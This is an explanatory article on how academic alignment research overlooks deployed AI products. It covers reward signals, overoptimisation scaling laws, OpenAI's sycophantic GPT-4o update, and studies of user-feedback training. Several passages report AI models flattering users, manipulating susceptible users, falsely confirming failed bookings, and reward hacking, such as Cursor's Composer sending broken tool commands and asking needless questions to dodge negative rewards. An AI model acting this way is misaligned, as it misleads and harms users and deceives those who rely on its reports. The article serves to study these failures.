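# What Academic Alignment Research Misses About Deployed AI Systems, and How Researchers Have Responded

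## How alignment is studied and how AI products are shipped

AI alignment means making an AI system act as its developers, its users and the people it affects intend, not only as its training signal rewards. Researchers work on it in universities, non-profit groups and the companies that train large models. Those companies also sell products, as do many other firms that build on their models. Practitioners, the people who build, test and run these products, deal with users whose wishes shift, software that keeps changing, and measurements that only stand in for what the company wants. Most alignment papers assume these difficulties away. How far academic research has neglected them depends a good deal on what one counts.

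### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pre-training. The resulting model can write fluently but doesn't consistently answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers then train it to do both, in a stage called post-training.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually plain account of how one company trains its models. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them. Staff first fine-tune the model to imitate example responses, some written by people and some by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several responses to a prompt and the training system rates them. The system then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output)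 to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

The ratings come from reward signals. OpenAI lists the questions behind its own: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), whether users like them. No single score covers all that, so a product usually combines several. In the simplest arrangement, training pushes the model to raise a weighted sum,

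R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y),

where x is the prompt, y the response, each r one reward signal and each w the weight that the developers give it. OpenAI gives no formula in its account, and real systems may well combine signals in less tidy ways. The company does state that the set of signals and their relative weighting shape the behaviour at the end of training. The sum makes it easy to see why: a new signal, or a heavier weight on an old one, reduces the relative pull of everything else.

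Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of getting such a signal. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training needs ratings for far more responses than people could read, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the human choices and use its predictions as the score. Some developers instead have another AI system compare the responses using written principles. Either way, the assistant learns to produce responses that the reward model predicts will be preferred, and both the predictions and the judgements they are based on can be wrong.

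### The usual experiment

Suppose a university researcher has a new way of training models to refuse requests for help with fraud. She downloads a model with public weights, assembles 500 fraudulent requests, and uses a grading program to measure how often the model refuses before and after she applies her method. Refusals rise from 70% to 90%, and she writes the paper. The numbers are invented, but it is standard to test a single objective on a fixed model with a fixed set of prompts and report a single score.

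Working like this lets the researcher credit the gain to her method, because only one thing varies. Another group can download the same model and prompts to check her result, and reviewers can compare her 90% with someone else's 85%. She also doesn't need users or a company's permission. But she doesn't learn whether the model now also refuses a bank clerk who wants to recognise fraud, or how it behaves when given a customer-service prompt and a search tool.

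The researcher's experiment is what *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) calls a model-level evaluation. A product-level evaluation would include the interface, the workflow and the setting in which people use the system. Companies run model-level tests too. Practitioners call it offline evaluation when they test a model on a fixed set of prompts, before or apart from real use, and this is essentially the same as the researcher's experiment. At a company, though, more steps follow.

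### One update on its way to users

In May 2025, OpenAI described how it updates ChatGPT. Teams separately test many small adjustments to the training process, then combine them into one candidate model. The company had released five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o, then its main chat model, in about a year.

OpenAI runs offline evaluations of the candidate model's mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and treats the results only as a proxy for how useful the model is to its users. Experienced staff also spend considerable time talking to the model, in what they call "vibe checks", to catch problems that automated tests miss. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, it can be very hard to pick out what is off about an oddly behaved model, and relying on such impressions feels risky.

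At the time of the account, the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (confident invention of facts) and deception, but used those tests more to track overall progress than to block a release. For its most capable models, the company adds checks for severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack the model to find its failures.

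The company next runs a small A/B test. It gives the new version to a few randomly chosen users and compares them with users of the old one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between side-by-side responses, and usage patterns. This is the first time anyone has used the new version for an ordinary purpose of their own. If the figures look good, the company extends it to everyone, which can take as little as two days, and monitors the results. If the release goes badly, staff can rewrite the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, or restore the previous model. Restoring it took around 24 hours in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

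That account is about a year and a half old. In it, OpenAI announced changes, including an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to try a model early. The details have probably changed since then, and other companies may follow a different order.

A company that trains its own large models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is usually called a lab. It can change any part of its system, including the training examples, reward signals, weights, filters and interface. A deployer builds a product on a model that another company trained, and usually accesses that model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. It cannot change the weights, but it can choose among models, write prompts, and design the scaffolding, which is everything around the model in a product: the system prompt, document retrieval, memory, tools, filters and interface.

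*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how deployers use that freedom. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners behind 86 systems in production or pilot use, all of them agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, and 14 relied on prompting an off-the-shelf model without adjusting any weights. The study reports 79% reliance on handwritten prompts. Three-quarters of teams used A/B tests or expert feedback instead of a formal benchmark. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, and they warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Still, most of these teams cannot apply a better reward signal proposed in a paper and have to wait for a laboratory to adopt it.

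Deployed products can also carry high stakes. One product in the interviews by van der Maden and colleagues turns conversations between clinicians and patients into medical notes, and its makers have to check for errors that could reverse a diagnosis. A laboratory's precautions do not necessarily carry over to such a product. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that many of the guardrails in an app like ChatGPT may be absent when a deployer calls the same model through an API, and that safety then becomes the deployer's responsibility. They found little or no published research on how widely or how well deployers put guardrails in place.

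### Counting the papers

Strauss and colleagues also tried to measure how much research deals with AI systems in use. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). They filtered these with a keyword search of titles and abstracts and then with a language model, which left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 academic and 383 corporate. For most of the analysis they split each paper among institutions by authorship, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counts as half an OpenAI paper.

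Their best-known result is that only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones tackle high-stakes deployment topics. These are shares of all generative-AI papers after the adjustment for authorship (67 of 1,527 for companies and 217 of 3,578 for universities), not shares of the 1,178 safety papers. The 67 and 217 papers come from a separate keyword search for eight topics, and many of the papers it caught are not safety research.

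| Topic | Academic papers | Corporate papers | Share classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Accuracy (hallucination, coding errors) | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Behaviour (sycophancy, persuasion, addiction) | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Commerce (advertising, marketing, hiring) | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
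| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

The rows add up to slightly more than the totals, presumably because of rounding or because a paper can match more than one topic. Universities published a little over twice as many papers as companies, but about six times as many on medicine. The two groups published almost the same number on accuracy, so the topic made up about twice as large a share of the companies' papers. Companies may focus on accuracy because hallucinations and coding errors are the failures paying customers notice first, but this can't be determined from the counts.

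The difference between 4% and 6% matters less than the fact that both figures are low. The paper's appendix gives smaller adjusted totals, 1,272 corporate and 3,140 academic papers, which raise the shares to about 5% and 7%. Company researchers work for the organisations that hold the usage records, yet they published on these topics no more often than academics, who see almost none of those records. Strauss and colleagues also had language models review the papers on testing and evaluation. Only some 15 to 35% dealt substantively with systems after release, and these too split about evenly between the two groups. So the divide is between research and deployment at least as much as between universities and companies. It can also exist within one company. OpenAI had research under way on users' emotional reliance on its models, but in May 2025 that work was not yet part of the process for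 approving a release.

The count relies on a keyword search, which finds a paper's topic but is a poor guide to its method. A paper whose abstract mentions clinicians counts under medicine even if it only scores a model on exam questions, while a study of real chat logs may match none of the keywords. Part of the wider finding that corporate work concentrates on the stage before release follows from the labels. Each safety paper could go into only one of eight categories, one of which is called "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)", so some papers on sycophancy and persuasion ended up there. The sample also leaves out system cards, the reports in which laboratories describe the testing of a new model, and it stops in March 2025. Finally, the choice of topics was not neutral, since the paper comes from the AI Disclosures Project and mainly recommends that companies open their deployment data to outside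 researchers, though that is no reason to dismiss the numbers.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) is a newer and larger count that covers the evidence papers use instead of their topics. It used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities. Of the 2,182 safety papers identified, 93.8% relied on automated metrics, 1.1% on studies of people and 0.4% on audits. Only 0.8%, or about 17 papers in six years, drew on deployed systems. The share was higher among AI ethics papers at the same conferences, but still only 4.8%. Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, so the shortage isn't due to the field being small.

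These figures have several limitations. The models classified papers using only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed deployment data that was not mentioned there. The corpus excludes preprints, workshops and industry reports, where laboratories often publish, and the count does not separate universities from companies. It also uses a narrow definition of safety, centred on misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broader definition and counted 6,442 papers on safety and ethics together, 2,874 of them purely on safety. Silva compared the two collections and found that, of the papers in both that the earlier count had labelled as safety, only 27% met the narrower definition. Most of the others were classified under reliability or general machine learning.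 A total is therefore informative only alongside its definition. However, the share of papers using deployment evidence is so low that it would remain small even if a fair number of papers were misclassified.

Research on responsible AI in industry is a large exception to the claim that academics ignore practice. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) covers 161 studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, that engaged directly with people who work on AI in industry, and 87% of these studies had academic authors. The yearly number rose from two in 2019 to 49 in 2024. Practitioners in these studies report too little training, uneven support from their organisations and tools that don't fit their daily work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, three observed practitioners at work and two ran controlled experiments. Academics have thus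 collected many practitioners' accounts of their products, but these accounts are not direct observations of how the products behave.

### What each side gets paid for

Academics advance by publishing new results that reviewers can compare with old ones. In a survey that predates today's chatbots, cited by van der Maden and colleagues, 77% of respondents said that they evaluated text-generating systems mainly to report results in papers, not to guide decisions about deployment. Most of the respondents were academics, and this focus on papers explains why the fixed experiment persists. Repairing the same retrieval fault repeatedly doesn't produce a publishable result. Practitioners work to deadlines, with limited resources and several departments to satisfy, and a finding that arrives after the launch has lost most of its value to them. Their employers also have reasons for secrecy, since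 a log that reveals bias or manipulation can become evidence in a lawsuit, and a description of what went wrong can help a competitor. Strauss and colleagues call this secrecy economically rational. They also found signs that published AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which they attribute partly to competition and partly to its shift from pure research to the Gemini product.

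Researchers move between universities and AI laboratories more easily than data does. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) and co-author Bharat Chandar describe friends and colleagues leaving academic posts, including at their own universities, Stanford and Texas, for laboratories whose staff use models months ahead of any the public can try. Both writers stayed in academia, and they give no figures. Strauss and colleagues describe researchers moving in both directions but found surprisingly little co-authorship between the two groups. If so many laboratory researchers trained at universities, ignorance of each other's methods can be at most part of the explanation for the gap. *Alignment Gaps*, a forum post by an Ericsson employee, lists alignment preprints that overlook closely related peer-reviewed work that uses different terms. For example, the original proposal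 to have two AI systems debate before a human judge does not mention some two decades of research on formal argument between software agents. One commenter disagreed with the criticism, replying that a paper on human psychology need not cite the literature on mice.

For product teams, the problems begin in training, when models are optimised for thumbs-up clicks and other stand-ins for quality. A/B tests have a similar problem, because a few weeks of engagement are weak evidence that a product helps its users. Tests before release can mispredict what a model will do in use, and models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Research mostly examines the model, but people use a whole product, which keeps changing after release. Safeguards add false alarms and needless refusals. Companies keep most of the records that would show how serious these problems are, so outside researchers have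 had to find substitutes.

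## Training on user feedback and other stand-ins for quality

Developers cannot directly compute whether an answer is good, so they train on a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for quality such as a reward model's prediction or the share of users who click thumbs-up. They choose a proxy because it mostly tracks quality among ordinary answers. But training favours the highest-scoring answers, and as it continues, more and more of them score well for reasons other than quality. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

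### One proxy and one optimiser

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, researchers at OpenAI, measured this failure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), shortly before ChatGPT came out. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the true quality of an answer. They used this gold model to choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those choices. Finally, they optimised a language model against one of the proxies and recorded how the gold reward changed.

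They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The gold reward followed a slightly different curve in each case:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gold reward, set to zero for the starting model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the optimised model's probabilities for different answers differ from the starting model's. The constant α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that rate. Both depend on things like the proxy's size and the amount of data used to train it.

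Either way, true quality rises, levels off and falls. It peaks at d = α/2β for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, true quality peaks at 1.0 when the system picks from about 150 answers. It falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000, although the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using n no higher than 1,000, then ran the experiment up to 60,000 and found that the formula still predicted the gold reward.

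Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because the model moves towards kinds of answers that were missing from the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model will keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy were the true reward plus well-behaved noise, some of the optimisation would be wasted on the noise, but quality would still rise. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimising against them harmed quality less. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, a common precaution, helped no more than stopping early would have, though the researchers suspected this result depended on their settings.

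The experiment is four years old and used small models. Later work has mostly extended its results. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same over-optimisation with this method, using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

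Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, the largest achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min{K, log M},

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, or d² in the earlier notation. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation. The logarithm is discouraging. Leaving constants aside, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling by only about 12%, and a developer who lets the model move further than the data supports risks over-optimising.

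Each of these experiments uses a model's judgement as the ground truth, which leaves out the possibility that the labels are wrong because people choose answers that only appear to be what they want. Gao and colleagues called this omission the main limitation of their work. It matters a great deal for a product that learns from clicks, since more clicks make the reward model better at predicting clicks without making clicks a better guide to quality.

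### Several signals, changed together

Product teams change both the signals in their weighted sum and the weights from one update to the next. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 1.0 on the main reward signal and 0.2 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

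frank: 1.0(1 − w) + 0.2w = 1 − 0.8w

flattering: 0.7(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.7 + 0.2w

Once w exceeds 0.3, the flattering answer scores higher, and training abruptly switches from pushing the model towards frankness to pushing it towards flattery. The change would be more gradual across thousands of prompts, each with its own threshold.

Now suppose three teams each propose a new signal with a weight of 0.12, and all three signals happen to score these two answers just as approval does. When each team tests its change alone, the frank answer wins by 0.904 to 0.724, so the change looks safe. When the company combines all three, the weight of the main signal drops to 0.64 and the flattering answer wins by 0.772 to 0.712, which no team could have found by testing only its own signal.

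### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this probably happened at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o that combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

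OpenAI believes that the changes each looked beneficial individually but together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory has a broad effect. The company called this an early assessment. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because the account includes no weights and no experiment that isolates one change from the others.

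Before release, offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, and the small group of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and its Model Spec explicitly discourages the behaviour. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of them named sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test than to these impressions and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

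By Sunday 27 April, the company could see from early usage and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm and began reverting to the previous version on Monday.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the same kind of clicks had gone into the reward. If users in the training data approved of flattering answers, similar users in the test would too, so a model trained to earn approval would score well by flattering them. A company can use a test scored by user approval to check whether training on approval worked, but not whether approval was a poor target. The testers' unease was vague, but it came from comparing the model with a written description of how it should behave.

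OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative or the A/B test looked good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process and would give more weight to hands-on testing. It had not announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small changes in future, along with their known limitations. The tests had also not kept up with how people used ChatGPT. OpenAI admitted that people had begun to use it for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

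### What researchers had already measured

Perez and colleagues had documented sycophancy before 2025, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites that paper as part of the evidence that the tendency often grows with model size. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found consistent sycophancy in five AI assistants and looked for a cause in Anthropic's preference data. They described each pair of answers by 23 features and used logistic regression to estimate which features made people prefer an answer. Other things being equal, people somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, though a reward model trained on such data also favoured truthful answers.

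Both papers had authors at Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI. About two years before the update, alignment research had already named the behaviour, published tests for it and pointed to human feedback as a likely cause. But tests for the behaviour were not among the results OpenAI used to decide whether to release the update.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, published five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) came even closer to OpenAI's situation by training models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to simulate the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated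 model.

Within a few rounds, the model became harmful in all four settings. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged drug use or violence when the simulated user wanted to hear that. It told users that their booking had gone through when the booking tool had returned an error. It played down the dangers of risky actions users were considering, and in political conversations it agreed strongly with whatever view the question implied.

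The researchers then made only a small share of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that just these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from cues in the conversation and treated everyone else properly. Average approval rates are poor at detecting this kind of harm, because they rise when the harmed users click thumbs-up.

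The usual remedies worked poorly. Even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training mix, it removed little of the harmful behaviour. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking task this stopped the false confirmations, but the model began to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to notice. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a laboratory that ran those tests before release could still have missed the problem.

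The users in all of these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic, particularly in the setting about risky actions. They instructed a language model to make the susceptible users gullible or overdependent, though they report that targeting still occurred when the conversation contained no such description. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments don't show how common manipulation is in real products, but they give good reason to think that user feedback is riskier than ratings from paid annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share, whereas conversations with users may reveal which of them it can please and how.

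### How a weak preference becomes a habit

If people only somewhat prefer agreement, it isn't obvious why a trained model should agree so much more than before. Shapira and colleagues work out the conditions. They consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 if the answer agrees with it and 0 if it corrects the user, and let r be the learned reward. Ideal reinforcement learning multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The β here is not the one in Gao's curves. It stands for the strength of optimisation. The change in the probability of agreeing is then

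Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance under the original model and Z is the rescaling factor. Under weak optimisation this comes down to a comparison of averages: agreement increases if agreeing answers earn a higher mean reward than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, rare answers with extremely high rewards can dominate, so a reward model that favours correction on average may still produce more agreement. The effect is also largest where the original model is undecided. If it almost always corrects a particular error, the training has little agreement to amplify.

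Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief from the user, such as a suggested wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n selection then increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts. Because the prompts were built to contain an error, the percentage is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary traffic.

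As a remedy, they derive a penalty to subtract from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example of the three teams, the flattering answer scored 0.06 higher than the frank one, so any larger penalty would put the frank answer ahead. They prove that a penalty of the right size changes the trained model as little as possible while keeping it no more sycophantic than before training. But the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and the detector is itself a proxy that training can exploit.

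In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) question how much blame the human judges deserve. They point out that agreeing with users is often right, since users are often right. They used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched the majority of human labels on 92% of the 299 examples they checked. The table gives their results for three collections of human choices. The gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

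| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

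The overall gaps are modest, and many of the positive ones come from claims that deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them. The last column is less reassuring for product teams, because Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by a wide margin when the user's moral or personal claim was wrong. Of the three groups, these voters are the closest to ordinary users clicking on answers to their own questions. The result fits OpenAI's suspicion of its thumbs data. However, the study did not train models on these choices, so it can't show how much sycophancy each dataset would produce.

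Replacing the human judge with an AI judge doesn't remove the pressure to flatter either. The Meta team had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 desirable values, without any mention of sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the team trained Llama 3.2 3B once with instructions that emphasised the value and once with instructions that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the value emphasised, 36.9% with its opposite emphasised and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The gap between the value and its opposite had grown throughout training and was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points. The team had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause problems, and 20 values chosen at random had mixed effects. The experiment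 shows how well-meant instructions can reward flattery but doesn't estimate how often they do.

The largest effect came after training, when the team gave 14 models a short profile of the user directly before a question, as a product with memory might. If the profile matched the user who was asking, inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 percentage points on average. It rose in every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and the effect weakened when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. The users were invented and the questions were designed to provoke agreement, so the figures measure how susceptible the models are, not how often they agree inappropriately in real use. Still, the results seem to support OpenAI's remark about memory better than OpenAI's own evidence did at the time. They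 also matter to deployers, who usually decide what a model reads about the user.

### What sycophancy does to users

Many tests of sycophancy need a correct answer for comparison. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an evaluation of medical and mathematical questions that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7% of cases, a model gave up a correct answer after the user objected. The larger figure also includes cases where a model dropped a wrong answer under pressure, so the measured rate depends heavily on how sycophancy is defined.

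Personal advice rarely has a correct answer. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) lists forms of sycophancy that can occur without one, such as siding with whichever party to a quarrel is asking, or accepting a doubtful description of the situation. It is designed to measure these with a validated questionnaire. Personal advice is close to the kind of use that OpenAI had underestimated, and a test built on factual questions would probably have missed much of the sycophancy in it.

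Experiments with people suggest that sycophancy harms users and that they are badly placed to report it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes participants who became more certain and more extreme in their attitudes after talking to a sycophantic model, and who rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic. Yet they rated the sycophantic answers as higher quality and were more willing to use them again. Another experiment, cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), found that sycophantic AI made people more confident in their position and less willing to repair a relationship. This is a serious problem for a company that trains on approval, because the people affected supply the positive feedback.

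*A Rational Analysis* treats sycophancy as a problem of sampling. Someone who suspects that a colleague dislikes him might ask an assistant about one incident after another. If the assistant picks out only the details that fit his suspicion, and he takes them for a fair selection, he will grow more certain however carefully he reasons. *SWAY* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy, similarly describes users becoming more confident without necessarily getting closer to the truth.

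*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* notes that more agreement from a model does not always lead to more trust or better outcomes, and that the effect depends on the task and on how the model expresses its agreement. In one technical task, sycophantic help kept people from correcting their misconceptions. Most studies of these effects cover short encounters, and a month of daily use could have larger effects or teach people to discount the praise.

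### Reward hacking in live products

Flattery is one case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the developer intended. Other cases are harmless, and one of them shows how a reward signal meant for one purpose can affect a model's other behaviour. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, mentions of goblins in its models' answers rose by 175%. The company traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, for which a reward signal had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest. A feedback loop during training then spread the habit to other modes.

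OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that this model mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. Staff noticed at once when they tested it. The company needed several model versions to find the cause, even though the word "goblin" is easy to count. Excessive agreement is harder to detect because no single word marks it.

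The coding company Cursor trains Composer, the model in its programming tool, on what users do with the results, which goes further than training on thumbs-up ratings. According to a summary in daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor turns billions of tokens of real interactions into reward signals and ships a new version every five hours. Frequent retraining should help in theory, as Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, covering the distance d in k rounds, each with a new reward model trained on fresh feedback, raises the final gold reward by βd log k. Cursor similarly says it learns from the current model's own behaviour because older data would raise the risk of over-optimising.

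In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of its edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether code survives is probably a better signal than a click, because bad code causes problems for the programmer who keeps it, but it is still a proxy. Cursor warns that models find easy ways to avoid a bad reward, and that the risk grows when the whole production system becomes part of the training. According to the daily.dev summary, the model in production learned to send broken commands to its tools, which avoided negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking users unnecessary questions. An unnecessary question leaves no edit for the user to reject, so a score based on rejected edits would not have penalized it.

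## Judging a product by engagement and short experiments

Companies also use proxies to decide which version of a product to release. Recommender systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube, Facebook and Netflix, have the longest record of this. In 2012, YouTube began optimising its recommendations for a combination of clicks and watch time instead of clicks alone. It reported that clicks fell in the short run but retention rose in the long run, so a team that judged the change by two weeks of clicks would have rejected it.

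In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected this case and many others after a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms and several academics. They define engagement as anything a user does with an item, such as clicking, commenting or watching. Retention is a user's choice to come back, which companies often measure by counting daily active users. The core of a ranking algorithm is typically a weighted sum of predicted engagements, much like the sum of reward signals used to train a chatbot.

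### Why teams settle for short-run measures

Ideally, a team would find out whether a change leaves users better off a year later, or at least still using the product. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a second workshop, with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts three days to three months. Everyone at the workshop agreed that platforms prioritise long-term results, over quarters or years, but can't run ordinary experiments for that long. So a team might have to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a new ranking algorithm will affect daily active users in six months.

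Retention is also hard to measure precisely, even though a subscription service can see who has cancelled by the end of a test. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026), a paper from Netflix, explains that most product changes affect retention too little for an everyday test to detect. Suppose 95% of members normally stay and a change raises this to 95.1%. By the standard formula, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs nearly 590,000 members in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many members. Most changes affect engagement more strongly, so a much smaller test can detect the difference.

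### When a proxy can replace the outcome

Medical researchers often judge a cancer drug by tumour size because deaths take years to count. The statistician R. L. Prentice set out in 1989 when such a substitution works. Let W be the treatment (here, the version of the product a user gets), Y the long-run outcome, S the short-run measures and X what the company knew about the user beforehand. The surrogacy condition is

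W ⊥ Y | S, X,

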